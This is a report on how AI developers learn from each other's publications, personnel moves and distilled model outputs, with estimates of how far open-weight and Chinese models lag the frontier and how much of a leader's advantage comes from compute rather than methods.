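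Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026, and dismissed it permanently on June 15. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that Li revealed any in a presentation during recruitment (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). She wrote that ruling otherwise could make employers liable whenever they asked about a candidate's past work. In July xAI gave notice of an appeal, and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs (Stanciuc, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026). The case against Li is separate.

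Lin also held that merely receiving information is not misappropriation under federal law. Unless the appeal succeeds, a company can question a rival's engineer about past projects with little legal risk if it does not seek out secrets. In practice, the law does little to protect a finding as short as "use 20 tokens per parameter" once someone who knows it has left.

### Copying a model's outputs

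In the original form of distillation, one model, the student, learns to match the probabilities that another, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is

−Σ p(teacher) × ln p(student)

summed over the whole vocabulary. If the teacher gives "cold" a probability of 0.6 and "wet" 0.3, the student learns that both were plausible. A customer of a commercial service usually receives only the chosen word. A rival therefore collects a large number of written answers and trains its student to predict them like any other text.

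The teacher model's answers are useful because they can include reasoning, code and the steps of long tasks, all of which are expensive to get from people. A rival can also use the teacher to grade the student model's work and then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek demonstrated the effect openly with its own model. It trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Epoch AI compares the results:

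| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student beat the 9.3 percent that OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored on the AIME. The examples contained around 4 billion tokens, so training the largest student once on all of them would take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. But Alibaba had already pretrained that student on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as R1. Distillation needed very little compute for the last step, but it still depended on a good pretrained model.

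### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using the outputs to train competing models. The last column below assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Nathan Lambert.

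| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Tokens, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use | 130 billion |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and saw MiniMax redirect almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic competes with these companies, campaigns for export controls and did not publish the records behind its conclusions. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity around the same time, which makes the general charge more credible.

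The three campaigns differ so much in scale that using one word for all of them is misleading. On these assumptions, DeepSeek collected less than half as many tokens as it used to train its own small student models. That could have helped with grading, where a short answer is enough, but it is too little to account for much of a leading model. MiniMax collected nearly a hundred times as much as DeepSeek, enough to matter a good deal in post-training. Later campaigns were apparently larger. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes one by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges, about nine times as many as the first three combined.

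It is uncertain how much compute distillation saves, but Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold gain across a broad range of tasks. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of its training. Another is that people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. Neither comparison measures compute directly. Savings on a single mathematics test can be far larger, but student models trained this way often do worse on tasks their developers did not target.

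A threefold saving would shrink a tenfold disadvantage in compute to a little over threefold. Epoch AI considers distillation the best explanation it examined for how developers with less compute could keep up, but doubts that it covers the whole gap. These developers still need to run large-scale reinforcement learning themselves, and a leader can withhold its best model from them.

In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Toner had told senators in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason these companies followed so closely. Toner thought several other factors mattered at least as much, including the Chinese researchers' own innovations.

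Toner's position fits the public evidence better. The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, and they don't estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it. They also say DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among other models, to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, or may have evidence they cannot publish, but distilling those two models cannot account for the original versions.

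### What could replace a missing paper?

Through distillation, a follower can get some of a leader's results and approach its performance for less money, but it doesn't learn how to plan a larger training run. A million answers from Claude don't contain the learning rate, the amount of training text or the exponent of a scaling law. Scaling papers provide this kind of knowledge but not the results, so the two are more useful together than either is alone.

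People who move between developers could spread the same knowledge as a paper, but slowly and to few others. For each of the main cases, the table shows how the knowledge would most likely have spread if the developer had published nothing. The delays are rough estimates based on the dates of actual job moves and releases.

| Missing publication | Likely substitute | Who would have learned | Delay |
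|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scaling laws, 2020 | Authors who left OpenAI | Anthropic | About a year |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | Authors who left DeepMind | Mistral and a few others | About a year |
| o1 chart, 2024 | The released model | Everyone, but not the method | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 report, 2024 | The downloadable model | Everyone, but not the training settings | None |

If the Chinchilla correction had spread through Mensch's move to Mistral, the delay would have been 13 months, close to Mansfield's averages. Mistral would then have had its own reason to keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters secret. Other developers could have guessed the ratio from an open-weight model only if its developer had disclosed how many tokens it used, and Mistral did not disclose this for its first model.

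Other developers needed the o1 chart least, because the released model was enough evidence on its own. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the result within about two weeks. Without a paper on DeepSeek's V3, a skilled engineer could still have read the number and size of its experts from the released files. But the 8-bit training, the way DeepSeek balanced the experts during training, and the tests of each choice would have stayed hidden until someone revealed them or another team worked them out.

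Rumors can replace publication only for the shortest findings. A company that hears "train smaller models on more text" in conversation can run its own tests, but a fitted formula or a table of settings is too detailed to pass on reliably by word of mouth. The companies best placed to hear such rumors also have the compute to test them, so keeping a paper secret would delay developers with few contacts and little compute more than it would delay the leader's closest rivals.

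## How far behind are followers, and did the gap move after major publications?

In 2026, the best open-weight models matched closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, on general tests after about two to six months. They were further behind on tests with secret questions. Followers took longer in the early 2020s, when Meta needed 23 months to release an open model that matched GPT-3. Measurements since 2023 conflict on whether the gap has kept narrowing, and they do not establish that any particular publication changed it.

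### How to calculate a lag

The simplest method starts from a follower's score and looks backward. If a follower releases a model on date D, and T is the first date on which any leader offered a model with at least the same score, then

lag = D − T

In mid-June 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2. It scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates from a set of difficult benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level on March 5, so the lag was 3.4 months, as yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

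This backward-looking lag measures how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current level. It doesn't predict how long the follower will take to catch up to where the leader is now. When GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 on the same index.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, July 2026) estimated that, looking backward, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier. Looking forward, it projected from recent trends that Moonshot would need 8.6 months and Z.ai 8.8 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. These projections depend on the trends continuing.

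The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because a lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If a developer releases a model every two months, and each is two months behind on its first day, the lag rises to four months before the next release and averages three. Studies that measure only on release days therefore report shorter lags than studies that average over every day.

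Epoch AI averages over the calendar. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and estimates how difficult each one is, which makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI did the following:

1. It found the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. It drew many random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated the scores from each sample, to see how uncertain they were.
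3. It looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better, meaning that the open model beat it in at least 5 percent of the samples.
4. It counted the days since that date.

The average was four months under the 5 percent rule, which resolves uncertainty in the open model's favor. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months.

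### One model, two to eight months behind

The choice of tests can matter even more. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, and estimates of its lag range from two to eight months. The longest estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a figure in between.

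| Tests | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

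p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On the scale it uses to report them, V4 Pro has 800 points, Opus 4.6 has 999, and GPT-5.5, which came out a day before V4 Pro, has 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

V4 Pro did worst on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. It scored 90 percent on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, close to Opus 4.6's 91 percent. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 percent, compared with 60 percent for Opus 4.6. On a mostly secret set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46 percent, compared with 63 percent for Opus 4.6.

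CAISI belongs to a government that sees China as a rival, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA score. It weighted the five fields equally, so cybersecurity, one of V4 Pro's weak areas, counted for a fifth of the total. Someone who gave cybersecurity less weight could reasonably estimate a shorter lag.

An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks found the same difference between public and private tests. It set target scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model reached each target. In 2026, open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

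The most likely explanation is that open-weight developers train on tasks that resemble the public tests, or fail to remove all the test questions from their training data. Closed developers do this too, but they have more paying customers to learn from and may care less about benchmark scores. Another possibility is poor hosting. People who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to run Chinese models, so that the developers never see the questions, and some of those companies run the models badly. Poor hosting cannot explain V4 Pro's results at CAISI, because CAISI ran the model itself.

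Estimates for Kimi K3 varied just as widely. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model overturned estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 estimated that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. That index gives 58 percent of its weight to short coding problems and agent tasks, in which models use software tools, and K3 was good at both. Its estimated lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index, which also covers advanced mathematics. K3 still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model in that subject.

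### The record since GPT-3

How long competitors took to match GPT-3 depends on what counts as catching up. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper, but did not publish it for another year. The first publicly announced English-language model to equal GPT-3 was Jurassic-1, 15 months after the paper. Outside researchers could not get the parameters of an equally good model until Meta released OPT-175B after 23 months, and they had to apply for access. Rethink Priorities was 90 percent confident that in November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, nobody could simply download a model that was clearly better than GPT-3.

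Cottier, who did that research, later led a study for Epoch AI. According to TIME, the study found in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

But Raschka puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind. Both figures can be right. Epoch AI started from GPT-4 and looked for the first open model to match it. Raschka started from Llama's score and looked for the first closed model to reach it. Llama had passed GPT-4 by then, so that model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 71 days earlier. Measuring from a famous leading model gives longer lags when followers improve in large, infrequent steps.

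In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023. Much of the apparent fall from the earlier estimate of a year must come from the change of method, because the two estimates cover much of the same period. If open models had really been a year behind until the autumn of 2024, the average since January 2023 would have been at least about seven months, even with no lag afterward.

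*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026), argues for dividing the record into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, rather than treating it as a single trend. A leader opens a gap at the start of each era, and followers then work out what it did and catch up. After OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months to match it on the tests SemiAnalysis used. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier, Kan and colleagues treat as the start of the era of agents, Moonshot took 4.8 months to catch up. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

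Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the leaders also began releasing smaller advances. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a leading model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. A follower can match a smaller advance sooner without getting any closer to the leader's latest work. The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's original R1 had beaten o1 on the AIME in January 2025, but Cloutier and colleagues count the gap as closed only in May, when DeepSeek updated the model.

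Cybersecurity has the most consistent recent measurements. AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, and that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026. It warned that this did not show whether open models would also match the large jump in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

A joint test by the British and American institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), suggests that catching up would take longer. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. In 41 tasks based on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never took full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in about 20. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives Epoch AI's estimate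 from October 2026.

Other recent figures cover longer tasks and visual reasoning. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits a trend to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

| Source | Date | What it measured | Open-weight lag |
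|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
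| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of the gap also grew slightly in points, from about 7 to 8, which is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The 90 percent interval for the newer figure runs from 7 to 11 points, so the gap may not have grown.

### Open, Chinese and compute-poor are different things

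Most of these studies compare open models with closed ones, but people often quote the results as a gap between China and the United States, or between developers with little compute and those with a lot. Since 2025 the three comparisons have often involved the same models, because the best open-weight models have mostly come from Chinese developers, who have had much less compute than OpenAI or Google.

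Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 177 days behind the closed leaders, according to Raschka, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of data centers, was therefore about three months behind a Chinese start-up, and China led in open models.

In 2023 and early 2024, the best open models often came from Meta, a rich American company. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that before Llama 3.1, the lag was notably longer for Chinese open models than for open models in general. Since then, the two lags have been almost the same. A long series of open-weight lags therefore measures different developers at different times. Their compute also differed, since DeepSeek's V3 used about one-eleventh as much as Llama 3.1 405B, an earlier leading open model.

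Chinese developers don't release all their models openly, either. In September 2025 Alibaba kept the parameters of Qwen3-Max private. Epoch AI scores it at 144.9, slightly below the 145.8 of an open model that Alibaba had released two months earlier. Counting only open models would have made little difference to an estimate of Alibaba's lag at that point.

Open-weight models can also lag because of a business decision. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the company's o1 from almost eight months earlier. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, a closed model that scored 150, so it already knew how to build a better model than the one it had released openly.

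Moonshot and OpenAI offer a better comparison for compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored 148.2, within two points of GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about a tenth as much training compute as GPT-5, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. This is only one pair of models, and Epoch AI has no compute estimates for most of the leading closed models of 2026.

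### The lags beside the publication dates

The table compares lags around the main publications. Each row uses the most similar measurements available, but only the figures in days come from a single method.

| Publication | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scaling laws, January 2020 | no comparable figure | 7 months from GPT-3 to Gopher, 23 to an open equal |
| DeepMind's Chinchilla, March 2022 | 23 months from GPT-3 to OPT-175B | 16 months from GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B |
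| OpenAI's o1 chart, September 2024 | 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B | 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 |
| DeepSeek's R1 paper, January 2025 | 130 days for R1 itself | 95 days for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The fall from 23 months to 16 after the Chinchilla paper is consistent with the paper having helped followers, but greater compute could also explain it. Meta was the follower both times, and Epoch AI's data show that it used about 90 times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B as for OPT-175B. The Chinchilla correction was equivalent to at most about a threefold increase in compute at GPT-3's scale. OpenAI had also published GPT-3's design in detail and withheld GPT-4's, so the same comparison could be used to support the implausible conclusion that secrecy helps followers catch up faster.

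The lag rose from 71 days to 130 after o1. OpenAI published the chart on the day it released o1-preview, and the model itself increased the lag. Even if the chart helped rivals a great deal, the lag would have jumped that day and fallen only later, as they finished their own reasoning models.

In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. DeepSeek published its method together with the model, which had just caught up with o1, so the small gap reflects what DeepSeek had already achieved. The paper could affect other developers only afterward. If it had mainly helped followers, we might expect the gap to have kept shrinking.

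Studies disagree about how far DeepSeek's V3, released 25 days before R1, lagged behind. By yaroslavvb's measure, it was 9.8 months behind, the widest gap that measure records. V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, released in early March 2024, on an index of today's hardest tests, which suit reasoning models. Epoch AI's 2025 scores place V3 between models released in September 2024, a lag of about three months. The analysis of 17 benchmarks smooths its results over time, so V3 and R1 fall in the same low stretch of its curve.

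The studies still disagree about how the lag changed after R1. It fell in cybersecurity, according to AISI, and on the index yaroslavvb uses, but it rose slightly on Epoch AI's index and more clearly in the analysis of 17 benchmarks. One could therefore cite a series to argue that R1's publication helped followers, or that it didn't.

### Why the dates cannot show cause

There are too few publications to separate their effects from chance, and several came close together. OpenAI's o1 chart and DeepSeek's V3 report and R1 paper all appeared within 130 days of each other. A fall in the lag in the summer of 2025 could be an effect of any of them.

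Training also takes time, and the amount varies by company. Moonshot released a model based on V3's design about seven months after DeepSeek's report, and Mistral released one after almost a year. A paper's effect therefore has no single date by which it should be visible, so an analyst who can choose the date can usually find a change in the gap.

Compute also became cheaper over the same period. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later. A good part of that saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. These chips would have helped followers catch up faster even if nobody had published anything.

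Distillation could also have shortened recent lags without help from papers. A developer can combine the two, taking the method from a paper and the training examples from a rival's model.

The leaders' best models are often missing from the data. In mid-2021, DeepMind appeared to have nothing to match GPT-3, but it had finished a better model months before. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training it, and Cloutier and colleagues suggest a delay of about 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. If a follower releases its models sooner after training, the difference in release dates makes it look closer than it is. Cloutier and colleagues point out that such delays are not new, so they may not affect the trend much. But scaling01 thinks that in 2026 American companies were holding back their most capable models because of legal uncertainty, which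 would make Chinese developers appear to catch up.

A paper that helps a leader and a follower equally leaves the lag between them unchanged, so the lag could stay steady even if publication saved everyone a great deal of compute.

### What a proper test would need

A better test would compare skills that a publication should affect with skills that it shouldn't. R1's method, for example, should help much more with mathematics than with recalling obscure facts. Suppose that followers' lag fell from nine months to five in mathematics after R1, and from eight months to seven in factual recall. Better chips and rising budgets would probably have helped with both, so the change to attribute to R1's method would be

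(5 − 9) − (7 − 8) = −3 months

Even this comparison would not separate the paper's effect from that of the downloadable model, because DeepSeek released them together. It would also be valid only if nothing else, such as distillation aimed at mathematics, affected one skill more than the other.

To carry out the test, researchers would need:

- scores for every important model since 2020 on the same private questions, with the developers' recommended settings
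- the date on which each model finished training, including models that the developer never released
- the compute used for each model and for the experiments before it
- internal records of when each company read a paper, tested its method and adopted it

The first item is obtainable for open-weight models and for closed models that companies still offer. Companies hold the other items. The adoption records would be the most useful, because they could show that a company had tried a method before the paper appeared, or had dropped its own approach a week after.

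The small number of models also limits the test. The best open model has changed only 23 times in the data that yaroslavvb uses, with lags between 2.2 and 9.8 months. If these lags typically vary by two months around their average, researchers would need about 32 such releases before a publication and 32 after it to distinguish a one-month change from chance. A three-month change would require about four on each side, which is feasible only if no other major publication appears during that period.

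## How much of a leader's advantage is knowledge rather than computing power?

A publication can remove only the part of a leader's advantage that comes from knowledge. The largest statistical study attributes 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to compute, but it depends on doubtful estimates of how much compute those models used. Anthropic, which knows its own figures, says that better methods have mattered more than compute. Methods could drive most year-to-year progress yet account for little of the gap between companies, as long as rivals learn them quickly. On rough figures for 2026, the knowledge that leaders had and their closest followers lacked was probably worth less than a fivefold increase in compute, and possibly nothing.

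### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and estimated each model's training compute, C, as 6ND. They then fitted this equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

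Here p is the share of questions a model gets right, corrected for guessing, and β₀ is a constant. The other terms separate the possible reasons for a high score:

- β measures how much additional compute helps.
- The period term is the improvement shared by all models released around the same time.
- The developer term is the advantage that one company's models have over others trained with the same compute in the same period.
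- The model term is whatever remains unexplained.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that scored 50 percent would score 69 percent.

Dividing any other term by β converts it into compute. The period term rose by 0.692 between the first part of the data, which ends in September 2023, and the last, which starts in July 2024:

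10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

Shared progress therefore had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 3.5-fold per year between the midpoints of the two periods.

The same conversion gives each developer's efficiency compared with a group of small developers:

| Developer | Efficiency compared with small developers |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 times |
| Microsoft | 60 times |
| OpenAI | 10 times |
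| Anthropic | 9 times |
| Google | 6 times |
| Meta | 5 times |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 times |

Each developer's effect in these figures combines its data, its engineers' skill, its methods and any help from larger models, so it doesn't measure secret algorithms alone. Microsoft and Nvidia rank highest partly because they specialized in small models that learned from the outputs of bigger ones, and the compute count leaves out the bigger models.

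The estimates for the leading closed developers are also very imprecise. The range within one standard error of OpenAI's estimate is 1.4 to 79 times, so the data can't show whether OpenAI had better methods than DeepSeek.

### How much of the best models' performance came from compute?

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores, and developer effects explain 14 percent. The 80 to 90 percent figure is for the highest-scoring models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute accounted for 77 percent of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first period, and 88 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model in the last.

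Between those two models, the score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, an increase of 2.5 on the equation's scale. The study divides it as follows:

- more compute: +2.9
- shared progress: +0.7
- developer effects: +0.3
- the individual model: −1.3

GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size, so compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement. OpenAI may have used its compute poorly, or GPT-4.5 may have used less compute than the study's estimate. OpenAI has never disclosed the amount, and that estimate comes from an outside website. If the true amount were a tenth as large, the contribution from compute would fall to 2.1 and the negative model effect would shrink to −0.5.

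Starting with Llama 2 also exaggerates the growth in compute, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, a more capable model, four months earlier. The study's figure for GPT-4.5's compute is about 190 times the leaked figure for GPT-4's, whereas the study has the top model's compute growing almost 5,000-fold in about a year and a half.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, which left DeepSeek's V3 as the top model, and again found that compute contributed the most. However, they put V3's training compute at 10^25.8 operations, which matches a count of all its 671 billion parameters. V3 uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the actual amount was about 3.3 × 10^24, or 18 times less. With their coefficient, this correction reduces compute's share of the improvement from Llama 2 to V3 from about four-fifths to about a quarter. That estimate isn't reliable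 either, because the coefficient would change if they recounted compute for every mixture-of-experts model.

Compute's estimated share for the best models, 80 to 90 percent, depends on a few uncertain entries and is probably too high. The study's broader finding, that models trained with more compute tend to score higher, doesn't depend on those entries. The data also leave out reasoning models such as o1, because the compute they use while answering questions would have distorted the comparison. When the team added ten of them, compute's share of progress at the frontier fell but remained the largest part.

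Methods clearly mattered below the frontier. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score 15 percent took 10^23.1 operations to train. Within about two years, a model trained with 10^21.4 operations could reach the same score, a 50-fold reduction. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to this reduction. Published methods can therefore be very useful to a company that wants last year's performance at a low price, even if they don't help it catch the leader.

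### Three ways to make up for less compute

*Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 essay by Epoch AI, examines whether a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute could compete by using that compute better. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The essay considers whether such companies could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the outputs of the leaders' models.

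A published scaling result helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both gain by the same factor, a tenfold gap between them remains tenfold.

Developers with little compute have some advantages as inventors. They need efficient methods more, and a risky experiment costs them less when their training runs are small. DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO are good examples of what they can do. But most compute at AI companies goes to experiments, so a richer company can test more ideas. In a model that Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, software progress is proportional to

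labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A leader with ten times a competitor's research compute and equally good researchers would make progress 2.8 times as fast. This figure depends on assumed exponents, but it is reasonable to think that more compute speeds up progress, since researchers can't learn which ideas work without running experiments.

Some inventions need little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, but Barnett thinks limits on compute alone probably wouldn't stop such work. A developer with little compute can therefore keep inventing, but it will find it increasingly hard to test its ideas at the scale of the leaders' models.

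Some methods work better in larger models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts brings a gain of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. Such a method increases a rich company's advantage even when everyone knows about it.

Copying has a similar weakness, because leaders can copy too. A leader can read DeepSeek's papers, inspect its models, and hire researchers from poorer companies and universities. Even a follower that learned a leader's method on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept working. MiniMax and Z.ai still use more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't have to do if they could copy everything they needed.

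Epoch AI also cites research on other industries showing that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10 percent. This isn't evidence that copying could replace ten times as much compute, although market value is not a measure of AI capability.

Training on a leader's outputs mainly helps the follower, but Epoch AI doubts that it could close a tenfold gap. Epoch AI calls the evidence limited and does not rule out that a major breakthrough could let a poorer company compete.

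### The case that secrets are worth more

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Lock down the labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. Leading American companies had stopped publishing their advances, and universities contributed little to the best models. Aschenbrenner therefore expected the companies to move far ahead of open models and of China if they kept their secrets from leaking. He pointed out that the US government was restricting chip exports to raise China's compute costs perhaps threefold, while American companies were leaking secrets worth just as much.

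Aschenbrenner's estimate assumes that methods become about 3.2 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a company would have to stay two years ahead in knowledge for its secrets to be worth ten times as much compute, and four years ahead for them to be worth a hundred times as much. He expected American companies to be years ahead by default, and thought that improvements made after pretraining would add to their advantage.

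So far, followers have stayed much closer than that. Even an eight-month lead in knowledge, the longest estimate for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, would be worth only about 2.2 times as much compute at Aschenbrenner's rate. But he also predicted that the secrets would leak, so the short lags show that the companies haven't kept such a lead, not that he was wrong about what well-kept secrets could be worth.

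The lags may also understate how much more the leaders know. Buck, who doubts that AI companies have much "secret sauce", points out that open-weight models follow closely behind the leaders despite less compute and worse data. A footnote adds that those models probably relied heavily on distillation, so their developers' algorithms are further behind than their scores suggest.

Anthropic made the strongest recent case for the importance of methods. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

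Outsiders had made large errors in estimating Anthropic's training compute. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In the discussion of Kaplan's figures on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov accepted that some Opus models must have taken less than 10²⁶, but noted that "most" still allows Anthropic's largest models to have taken more. The 10²⁶ limit includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not stay under it just by moving compute to a later stage of training. The software developer Willison (2025) also quotes a March 2025 statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

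Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check these figures, and Kaplan was arguing that regulators and companies shouldn't rely on training compute to judge a model's capability. But Anthropic knows how much compute it used, so Kaplan's statement has an advantage over outside estimates.

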